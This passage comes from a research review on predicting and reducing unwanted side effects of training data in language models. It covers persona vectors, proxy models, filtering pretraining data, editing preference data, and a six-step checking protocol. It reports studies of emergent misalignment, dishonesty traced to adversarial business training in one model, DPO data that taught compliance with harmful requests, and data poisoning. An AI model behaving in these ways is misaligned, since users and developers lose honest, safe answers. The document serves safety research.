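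Persona vectors are a more targeted version of this idea. A persona vector is a direction in a model's internal activity that corresponds to a trait such as "evil", usually calculated as the average activity on answers that show the trait minus the average on answers that do not. Projecting an example's activity onto the vector measures how far that activity points in the trait's direction. *Character as a Latent Variable in Large Language Models* (2026) found that training data which moved a model further along the "evil" direction led to more evil answers, and that data written in an evil character moved it further than incorrect advice did. But this comparison used the fine-tuned model's activity, so it explains an effect only after training. A forecast would have to project the data using only the model from before fine-tuning.

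Some evidence suggests that the right directions exist by then. In *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026), vectors taken early in an OLMo model's pretraining could still strengthen or weaken the same traits in the finished assistant. However, a projection covers only the traits someone has thought to look for, and averaging it over a dataset hides small clusters in the same way.

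Bhalla, Loeffler and colleagues (2026), in *Anatomy of Post-Training*, did not need to name the traits first. They studied preference data, in which each prompt has a preferred answer and a rejected one. Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains a model on this data to make the preferred answers more likely relative to the rejected ones. They grouped related features from a sparse autoencoder, then measured which groups were more active in the preferred answers than in the rejected ones for each part of the dataset. Training should strengthen the features in those groups.

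The researchers applied this method to Llama-3.1-8B and Dolci, a widely used open dataset. Their predictions explained 90% of the variance in how much each group of features changed during training. The method also revealed that some examples in Dolci teach a model to comply with unsafe requests, and the model did worse on a safety test after DPO, as this suggested. Finding a side effect in an ordinary dataset is stronger evidence for the method than predicting one that somebody deliberately built into the data. But the researchers measured the 90% on prompts from Dolci, so it does not show how well the method predicts behaviour on unfamiliar inputs.

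Forecasts for particular kinds of prompt were less accurate, explaining 58% of the variance. Bhalla and colleagues attribute this to the size of the clusters, which often made up only about 0.1% of the data, too little to change the model noticeably. Most small clusters therefore do not have large effects, but the method cannot identify the rare ones that do.

Their theory also describes a shift. If training rewards several independent concepts, the ideal trained model gives an answer y to a prompt x the log probability

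ln π*(y|x) = ln π₀(y|x) + (1/β) Σ ln cᵢ(x, y) + K(x)

Here π₀ is the model before training, cᵢ measures how strongly the answer expresses concept i, β limits how far the model can move from π₀, and K(x) depends only on the prompt. Each concept contributes its own term, much as each example does in a linear datamodel. The formula has no term for two rules that compete to explain the same data.

### Training a small model first

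The most direct way to forecast side effects is to train a smaller model, called a proxy, on the same data. Khaddaj, Engstrom and Mądry (2025), in *Small-to-Large Generalization*, tested how well this works for pretraining. They trained models of several sizes on each of ten training sets, including encyclopedia articles, books, scientific papers and selections of web text, and compared the models' losses on six test sets. If a proxy is reliable, a training set that gives it a low loss should also give the large model a low loss.

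Proxies with 57 million parameters usually predicted the loss of a 760-million-parameter reference model well, even though they used 175 times less computing power. The proxy's loss explained 99% of the variance in the reference model's loss on general web text and 97% on the trivia test, but only 65% on SQuAD, a reading comprehension test. The smallest proxies, with 40 million parameters, did poorly on both SQuAD and the trivia test.

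On two reasoning tests, small proxy models answered no better than chance, yet their losses still tracked those of the large model. The loss may therefore carry a useful signal even when a model scores zero on an all-or-nothing test.

A small proxy model can still miss a behaviour that has a real size threshold, even when researchers measure loss instead of score. In Gu and colleagues' experiments with invented biographies, the loss jumped along with the score, so neither measure, taken on a model below the threshold, would have done much to predict the jump. Khaddaj and colleagues compared average losses across very different training sets. Such averages can agree closely between a small and a large model even if one rare behaviour appears only in the large one. The results support using a proxy to choose between broad sources of text, but not to rule out a side effect.

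In a more direct test of forecasting unwanted behaviour, Chen and colleagues gave frontier models a table showing how weaker models had behaved after fine-tuning on the same dataset. The table raised the frontier models' AUROC from 0.57–0.64 to 0.72–0.76, with most of the gain coming from the first weaker model listed. Reading the data with the four-signal method still did slightly better, and it required no training on that dataset.

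Ye and colleagues also fine-tuned five other models on each dataset they had found with Qwen3-1.7B. The side effect appeared in all five for 72% of the datasets, and in Qwen3-14B, which is eight times larger than Qwen3-1.7B, for 82%. Unexpected effects transferred less often. When none of the three language models had identified a dataset's target, the effect appeared in all five fine-tuned models for only 53% of datasets, compared with 84% when all three had identified it.

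These figures are based on datasets that had already affected the small model, so they show how far a curator can trust a positive result but not a negative one. Negative results are the greater worry if a side effect appears only above a certain model size. In Schreiber and Goldstein's tests, the effect of insecure code tended to be stronger in larger models, so a small proxy could easily have made the data look safe.

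A regularity described in *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?* (2026) could make proxies more useful. The paper compares how often fine-tuned models show a trait in the area they were trained on (p_ID) with how often they show it elsewhere (p_OOD). Across models and fine-tuning settings, the two rates often follow a straight line once both are on a probit scale:

Φ⁻¹(p_OOD) = a + b Φ⁻¹(p_ID)

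Φ⁻¹ converts a percentage into the matching position on a bell curve, so that 50% becomes 0 and 97.7% becomes 2. A curator could fit the line to several small models and use it to estimate how far a trait will spread in a larger one. The estimate still requires the larger model's rate in the training area, which the curator would have to guess or measure in a short training run.

A straight line on this scale can look like a jump in ordinary percentages. In an invented case with a = −1.5 and b = 1, the rates are:

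| Trait in the training area | Trait elsewhere |
|---|---|
| 50% | 7% |
| 80% | 26% |
| 95% | 56% |
| 99% | 80% |

The last four points of progress on the narrow task add 24 points elsewhere. A forecast based on the line would anticipate this steep late rise. But if a model switched to a different rule, its result could fall far from the line, and earlier results on the line would not predict this.

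### Nearly identical datasets with opposite outcomes

A forecaster can do well on a varied set of datasets by recognizing obviously bad ones. A harder test would use pairs of datasets that are almost the same but lead to opposite outcomes. Nobody has yet published such a test for any of the four approaches.

Some studies came close to testing whether a method can forecast different outcomes from similar datasets. Wang and colleagues compared secure and insecure code, which are similar in most respects, but both made Qwen3-14B less safe. Its rate of unsafe answers rose from 40.8% to 47.9% after secure code and to 45.4% after insecure code. The method predicted 45.1% and 44.9%, which is the right order, but the predicted difference of 0.2 points is too small to mean much. Chen and colleagues used versions of the chat corpus with 0% and 10% sycophantic examples, which also overlap heavily, but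 did not report whether the forecaster could tell apart the pairs whose outcomes differed. Ye and colleagues' evolutionary search probably produced many suitable pairs, since it changed one aspect of a description at a time and then fine-tuned again, but the published collection contains only the datasets that worked.

Wang and Murfet's bracket experiment comes closest to a successful forecast of a switch. They correctly predicted which rule each of two changes to the data would favour. However, the two modified datasets differed considerably, and the method needed trained models that already followed each rule, so it could not have been used on a first training run or on a rule that no existing model had learned.

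Several experiments in earlier sections would provide better pairs, including Betley and colleagues' insecure code with and without a legitimate reason for the request, and Gu and colleagues' sets of 720,000 and 800,000 biographies. A benchmark could test whether a forecaster can pick which dataset in each pair will produce the behaviour. A forecaster that gave both the same probability would score 0.5, even if it ranked datasets well in general.

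## Changing the data and checking the result

Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Opus 4.8 (May 2026) reports that the previous model, Opus 4.7, was trained in business skills and in holding its own against adversarial agents. Anthropic found that this training had contributed to misaligned behaviour, including dishonesty, and left it out of Opus 4.8.

Andon Labs, an outside company, tested Opus 4.8 in Vending-Bench 2, a simulation in which a model runs a retail business. Andon Labs found no clear instances of the troubling behaviour that earlier models had shown there. But Opus 4.8 was less successful at running the business, because it fell for scams more easily and negotiated worse deals.

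The case shows that a developer can trace a side effect to part of the training and act on it, but not that removing this training switched which behaviour the model generalized. The system card does not say how much training Anthropic removed or compare two versions of one model that differ only in that training. Opus 4.8 differs from Opus 4.7 in other ways, which may also have affected its honesty. The card reports that Opus 4.8 is more open about flaws in code, but does not attribute this to the removal. Experiments on smaller models provide some of the missing comparisons.

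### Filtering knowledge out of pretraining

One kind of curation removes a subject from the pretraining data so that the model never learns it. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) filtered out biological knowledge related to weapons. They trained models with 6.9 billion parameters on 550 billion tokens. Their stronger filter removed every document that contained at least two terms from a blocklist, or 8.4% of documents in the main stage of pretraining. They repeated some of the remaining text for the filtered models so that all models trained on the same number of tokens.

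When the test did not list possible answers, the filtered models scored about as well as guessing on the removed subject, and their general knowledge did not suffer. They also resisted 10,000 steps of further training on text about the subject, whereas safeguards added after pretraining usually fail within a few hundred steps. However, the filtered models could still use the knowledge when a prompt supplied it. The researchers compared only two strengths of filter, which differed in the last 9% of training, so the results do not show whether the models' behaviour changes gradually or abruptly as filtering increases.

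Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, tested many more amounts. They used medicine as a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge and trained models with 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters. A classifier marked individual medical tokens, and the models either were not trained to predict those tokens or did not see them at all. In one series, they filtered between 3% and 50% of all tokens. As filtering increased, the models became gradually worse at medical text and, to a lesser extent, at other text.

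Loss falls slowly as computing power grows, so a moderate difference in loss corresponds to a huge factor in computing power, which makes the headline result sound more abrupt. On medical text, the largest filtered model did only as well as an unfiltered model trained with one 7,000th of the computing power. Removing whole documents gave a factor of about 30. If the reducible part of the loss were proportional to computing power raised to the power −0.05, that part would be 56% higher for a factor of 7,000 and 19% higher for a factor of 30.

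Rathi and Radford also flipped some of the classifier's labels at random. The first few extra errors weakened the filter considerably, and later ones made less difference. They worry that a sufficiently large model might grok a dangerous capability from the few examples that slip through. They saw no such threshold in their experiments, where filtering became more effective as the models grew.

### Adding text about AI systems

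In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) asked whether models behave badly partly because their training data contains so much text about AI systems behaving badly. They pretrained four versions of a 6.9-billion-parameter model. The first used unfiltered data. For the second, they filtered out most text about AI, replacing 9.3% of the main pretraining data. The other two used the unfiltered data plus synthetic documents, about 1% of the total, in which AI systems faced high-stakes choices. The systems behaved badly in one version's documents and well in the other's.

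Each test question offered one aligned and one misaligned action. The synthetic documents covered the scenarios in the questions based on articles, but not the scenarios in the questions based on textbooks.

| Pretraining data | Misaligned choices, article questions | Misaligned choices, textbook questions |
|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 45% | 40% |
| Text about AI filtered out | 31% | 22% |
| Documents about badly behaved AI added | 51% | 40% |
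| Documents about well-behaved AI added | 9% | 6% |

The last two rows are the most informative comparison, because both models trained on about the same amount of synthetic text about the same scenarios, and the main difference was how the AI systems in that text behaved. Their scores differ by 42 percentage points on the article questions and 34 on the textbook ones, a large effect for 1% of the data. Nearly all of that difference came from the good examples. On the article questions, the unfiltered model and the model trained on examples of bad behaviour both scored close to the 50% expected from guessing.

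Tice and colleagues tested only one amount of each kind of document and trained each version once, so their results cannot distinguish a gradual shift in behaviour from a switch. Their error bars include variation from the wording and order of the test questions, but not variation between training seeds. One percent of this dataset is more than 5 billion tokens, about 13,000 times as much text as the 250 poisoned documents in Souly and colleagues' backdoor experiments.

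### Editing post-training data

In Goodfire's *Probe-Based Data Attribution* (2026), Xiao and Aranguri studied a training side effect that nobody had deliberately introduced. OLMo 2 7B, an open model, refused certain harmful requests after supervised fine-tuning, but complied much more often after direct preference optimization (DPO) if the request included a formatting instruction such as a word limit.

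The researchers collected 150 requests that the model refused before DPO and answered after it. They used the difference in the network's activity between the refusals and the answers to calculate a single direction, which they call a probe and which is much like a persona vector. They then calculated the same kind of difference between the preferred and rejected answers in each of the 378,000 training pairs, and ranked the pairs by how well they matched the probe. In the top-ranked pairs, the preferred answer typically complied with a harmful request and the rejected one refused.

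| Change before repeating DPO | Fall in harmful answers |
|---|---|
| Remove the 30,000 top-ranked pairs | 63% |
| Swap the preferred and rejected answers in those pairs | 78% |
| Remove the data from the four worst of the 20 models that wrote it | 84% |

Swapping worked better than removing, as rewriting answers did in the abstention experiments described earlier. However, it slightly lowered the score on a mathematics test. The 30,000 pairs are 8% of the dataset, and removing them left more than a third of the harmful answers. That rate is an average over 120 test prompts, so what looks like a gradual shift may include prompts that switched from nearly always producing a harmful answer to almost never doing so. The researchers sampled 100 answers per prompt, enough to check for such switches.

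Two smaller studies also report gains from choosing data. Kowal, Paulo and colleagues (2026), in *Concept Influence*, fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B on only the 5% of a chat dataset that their filter rated safest. The model was as capable as one trained on all the data and scored lower for "evil" answers. Habibi, Lee and Seif El-Nasr (2026), in *Symbolic Mechanistic Data Attribution*, removed fine-tuning pairs that mainly affected unintended features. Accuracy rose by up to 4.5 percentage points, but the full set had only 200 pairs.

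### When filtering does little

Other attempts have failed. In *Data filtering works a lot worse than you would expect*, Rosser and Lee fine-tuned a partly trained OLMo 3 model on 25,000 examples and tried to remove seven behaviours, such as using bold text or telling users that their feelings are valid. They ranked the examples with several attribution methods, removed the top 10% or 25%, and retrained. For nearly every behaviour except refusal, this worked no better than removing the same number of examples at random.

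Only about 0.2% of the examples contained wording like "your feelings are valid", yet removing 10% of the data did not make such wording less common. Deleting all the bold formatting from the training text did not make the model use bold in fewer answers. Models trained only on coding problems showed all the behaviours except refusal, though some less strongly. Rosser and Lee suspect that the model had already learned most of these habits as part of an assistant character, and that almost any fine-tuning data would bring that character out. If so, no small cluster of fine-tuning examples controls these habits.

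The same methods worked better when the researchers knew which data were bad. They mixed 6,000 examples of risky financial advice with 6,000 ordinary ones, then tried different ways of removing half of the mixture.

| How they chose the 6,000 examples to remove | Bad examples left | Misaligned answers |
|---|---|---|
| None removed | 6,000 | 18.7% |
| At random | 2,981 | 13.9% |
| Influence functions (EK-FAC) | 1,751 | 12.2% |
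| Model activity | 1,942 | 6.1% |
| Probe | 1,417 | 2.7% |
| Language-model judge | 163 | 0% |

Misalignment generally fell as fewer bad examples remained, but the number remaining does not fully explain the results. Selection by model activity left more bad examples in the data than influence functions did, yet the resulting model gave only half as many misaligned answers. The examples it left may have been less harmful, or the difference may be due to chance.

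### A mixed result on UltraChat

Chen and colleagues, who built the forecasting benchmark described in the previous section, also used their forecasts to clean data. They took 1,000 conversations from UltraChat, a public chat dataset, all of which had passed OpenAI's moderation filter. They used the forecaster to identify failures that the data seemed likely to cause, then used a classifier to find and remove conversations that showed those behaviours. They repeated this until no forecast exceeded its normal level, removing 244 conversations in total.

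The table shows how much fine-tuning increased the choice of bad answers on multiple-choice questions, in percentage points averaged over 15 failure modes.

| Model | All 1,000 conversations | 244 flagged ones removed | 244 random ones removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B | 2.05 | 0.92 | 4.08 |
| Nemotron-3 Super 120B | 1.30 | 1.04 | 1.71 |
| GPT-4.1 | 1.28 | 1.17 | 0.73 |

Removing the flagged conversations helped all three models, but for GPT-4.1 removing random ones helped more. Only Qwen3.5-4B improved by clearly more than the half point that the researchers consider too small to matter. Even that result needs caution, because removing random conversations from the same model's data doubled the rise. Differences of one or two points may therefore depend on which conversations remain.

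The researchers then audited GPT-4.1's behaviour by having a language model hold conversations of up to 30 turns with it and score them from 1 to 10 for worrying behaviour. Training on all the data raised the average score by 0.13, compared with 0.09 for the filtered data. The uncertainty range for the second figure is −0.20 to 0.40, so the audit shows no clear advantage for filtering. In ten-turn audits, the filtered version did slightly worse.

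Filtering helped more when the data contained more sycophantic examples. After the researchers made 10% of the data sycophantic, filtering cut the increase in bad answers by 26% for Qwen3.5-4B and 59% for Nemotron.

### A protocol for checking a change

These studies suggest six checks, in the following order. Each one catches a different error.

**1. State the prediction.** Before training, the curator writes down which behaviour should change, in which direction, by how much, and whether as a shift or a switch. For the invented classifier, the curator might predict that with 2% blue circles in the training data, at least 45 of 50 runs will label nearly all unseen blue circles A, and that with 0.5%, at most five will. This prevents the curator from picking whichever measure changed and explaining it afterwards. If the curator checks 15 independent measures, each with a 5% false-alarm rate,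 the chance of at least one false alarm is 54% (1 − 0.95¹⁵).

A written prediction is also informative when it turns out to be wrong. O'Brien and colleagues expected that adding false information about the filtered subject would strengthen their safeguard, but it often raised the models' scores on that subject. They suspect that the false documents made the models better at guessing the test answers.

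**2. Removing a random set of equal size** separates the effect of the chosen examples from the effect of having less data. In Rosser and Lee's mixture, removing examples chosen by influence functions lowered the misalignment rate by 6.6 percentage points, while removing random examples lowered it by 4.8. With 800 test answers per model, the 1.8-point difference could easily be due to chance.

A random control must remove as much data as the filter it is compared with. Chen and colleagues first compared their filter with removing a random half of the data, twice as much as the filter removed. The reversal in GPT-4.1 appeared only when they removed 244 random conversations, the same number as the filter. Several random sets are better than one, because a single set may be unusual. When the change adds data, the control should add the same amount of similar text without the feature in question.

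**3. Matching length, format and training steps.** A model may respond to how the new examples look or how long it trained on them. Differences in answer length caused most of the apparent rapid realignment in Rao and colleagues' experiments, and differences in the number of updates caused most of the apparent threshold in Paulo and colleagues' experiments. O'Brien and colleagues avoided the second problem by keeping the number of tokens fixed. Swapping the labels in preference data keeps the texts, the dataset size and the number of updates the same.

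The format of the test can also mislead. On the multiple-choice test that O'Brien and colleagues started from, always choosing the longest of the four answers scored 46%, whereas random guessing should score 25%. They therefore removed the questions that other models could answer from the answer options alone.

**4. Running several doses and seeds** helps a curator avoid mistaking a lucky run for an effect, or a gradual shift for a switch. Detecting a modest change in the share of runs that show a behaviour takes far more than a few seeds.

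Cost is the main obstacle. Each of Tice and colleagues' pretraining runs took about 20,000 GPU-hours, so testing three doses with 20 seeds each would take 1.2 million GPU-hours, or $3 million at the $2.50 per hour that Goodfire used for its estimates. A curator can save most of this by starting every run from the same late checkpoint. Tice and colleagues found that adding documents about well-behaved AI only in a final stage of 1 billion tokens changed the pretrained model more than spreading ten times as many documents over all of training. Sixty runs of that length would take roughly 2,200 GPU-hours, or about $5,500, but they would not show any variation that comes from earlier pretraining.

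**5. Test behaviours outside the target.** A change can fix one problem and cause another, as it did when Opus 4.8 became easier to scam. Rathi and Radford found a less obvious example when they fine-tuned their filtered models to refuse medical questions. The model pretrained on data with whole medical documents removed also refused ordinary requests almost as often as medical ones, but the models with token-level filtering did not.

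A small average drop in performance can include large drops on individual tests. Tice and colleagues report that adding documents about well-behaved AI lowered performance on seven ability tests by an average of 2 to 4 percentage points. In the version that had these documents throughout pretraining, scores fell by 11 points on both a science test and a test of physical common sense. Some of this may be noise, because there was only one run per version.

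The tests should also include inputs that resemble the training data, since emergent misalignment can disappear on ordinary questions but remain when the input contains a cue. The target behaviour needs more than one kind of test, because the multiple-choice questions and the audit on UltraChat gave conflicting results.

**6. Rechecking at later stages of training.** Later training can erase or reverse an effect. Before post-training, Tice and colleagues' model trained on text about badly behaved AI made misaligned choices most often on the article questions. After all four models went through the same post-training, it made fewer than the unfiltered model. The researchers suggest that early exposure to bad behaviour may make that behaviour easier for later training to target. Testing only the pretrained models would have ranked these two datasets in the wrong order.

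The benefit of the good examples lasted through post-training. With a system prompt to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model trained on them then made misaligned choices 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the unfiltered model. O'Brien and colleagues found that the effect of their filter also survived harmless fine-tuning on Wikipedia text, while a safeguard added after pretraining quickly stopped working.

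None of the curation studies in this section carried out all six checks. Several controlled for the amount of data, but none ran enough seeds at enough doses to identify a switch.

### Whether attribution is worth its cost

A curator also has to decide how to find the examples to change. The position paper *Data Attribution Should Steer Pretraining* (Matlin, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2026) argues that attribution should not only rank the examples in one training run but also reveal properties of useful or harmful data that developers can turn into general rules for selecting new data. On a new dataset, these rules should beat less resource-intensive methods, such as text classifiers, given the same total budget, including what was spent discovering the rules. By the paper's own standard, its position fails if they cannot. The paper reports no new experiments.

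In 2025, Coalson and colleagues used influence functions to find the sources of toxic language in a small Pythia model. Removing the most influential 10% of documents reduced toxicity by at most 10%. Removing half reduced it by 33% but made the model noticeably worse at predicting ordinary text. After examining the scores more closely, they instead penalized about 2% of the tokens, which reduced toxicity four- to tenfold. Matlin and colleagues point out that this does not show whether the method would work on a new dataset or outperform a low-compute token classifier like the one Rathi and Radford built.

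Including setup costs can change which method is cheapest. Goodfire reports that its probe took 12 GPU-hours to rank the preference data, or about $30, compared with $320 for a gradient-based method and $500 for a language-model judge. These figures leave out the cost of building the probe. To find suitable requests, the researchers generated 8,000 prompts and sampled 100 answers to each from two versions of the model, both with and without the formatting instruction. A language model then had to score 3.2 million answers, about four times as many as in the training data. If scoring each one cost as much as scoring an answer in the training data, building the probe would cost over $2,000. The probe would then be worthwhile mainly if the curator could use it on several datasets, or if its better results justified the price.

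Comparing methods at equal total cost is fair for routine curation, but the outcome will depend on which problems the comparison includes. In Rosser and Lee's mixture, the language-model judge found 97% of the bad examples, because a reader can recognize risky financial advice. A test made up of such cases would favour cheap classifiers. But a classifier built to detect bad text would be unlikely to flag the 500 sentences that changed the rule in Qin and colleagues' grammar data, and influence scores computed at the end of training could miss them too. A comparison for people worried about switches in generalization would need cases like these, with retraining to establish which examples mattered.
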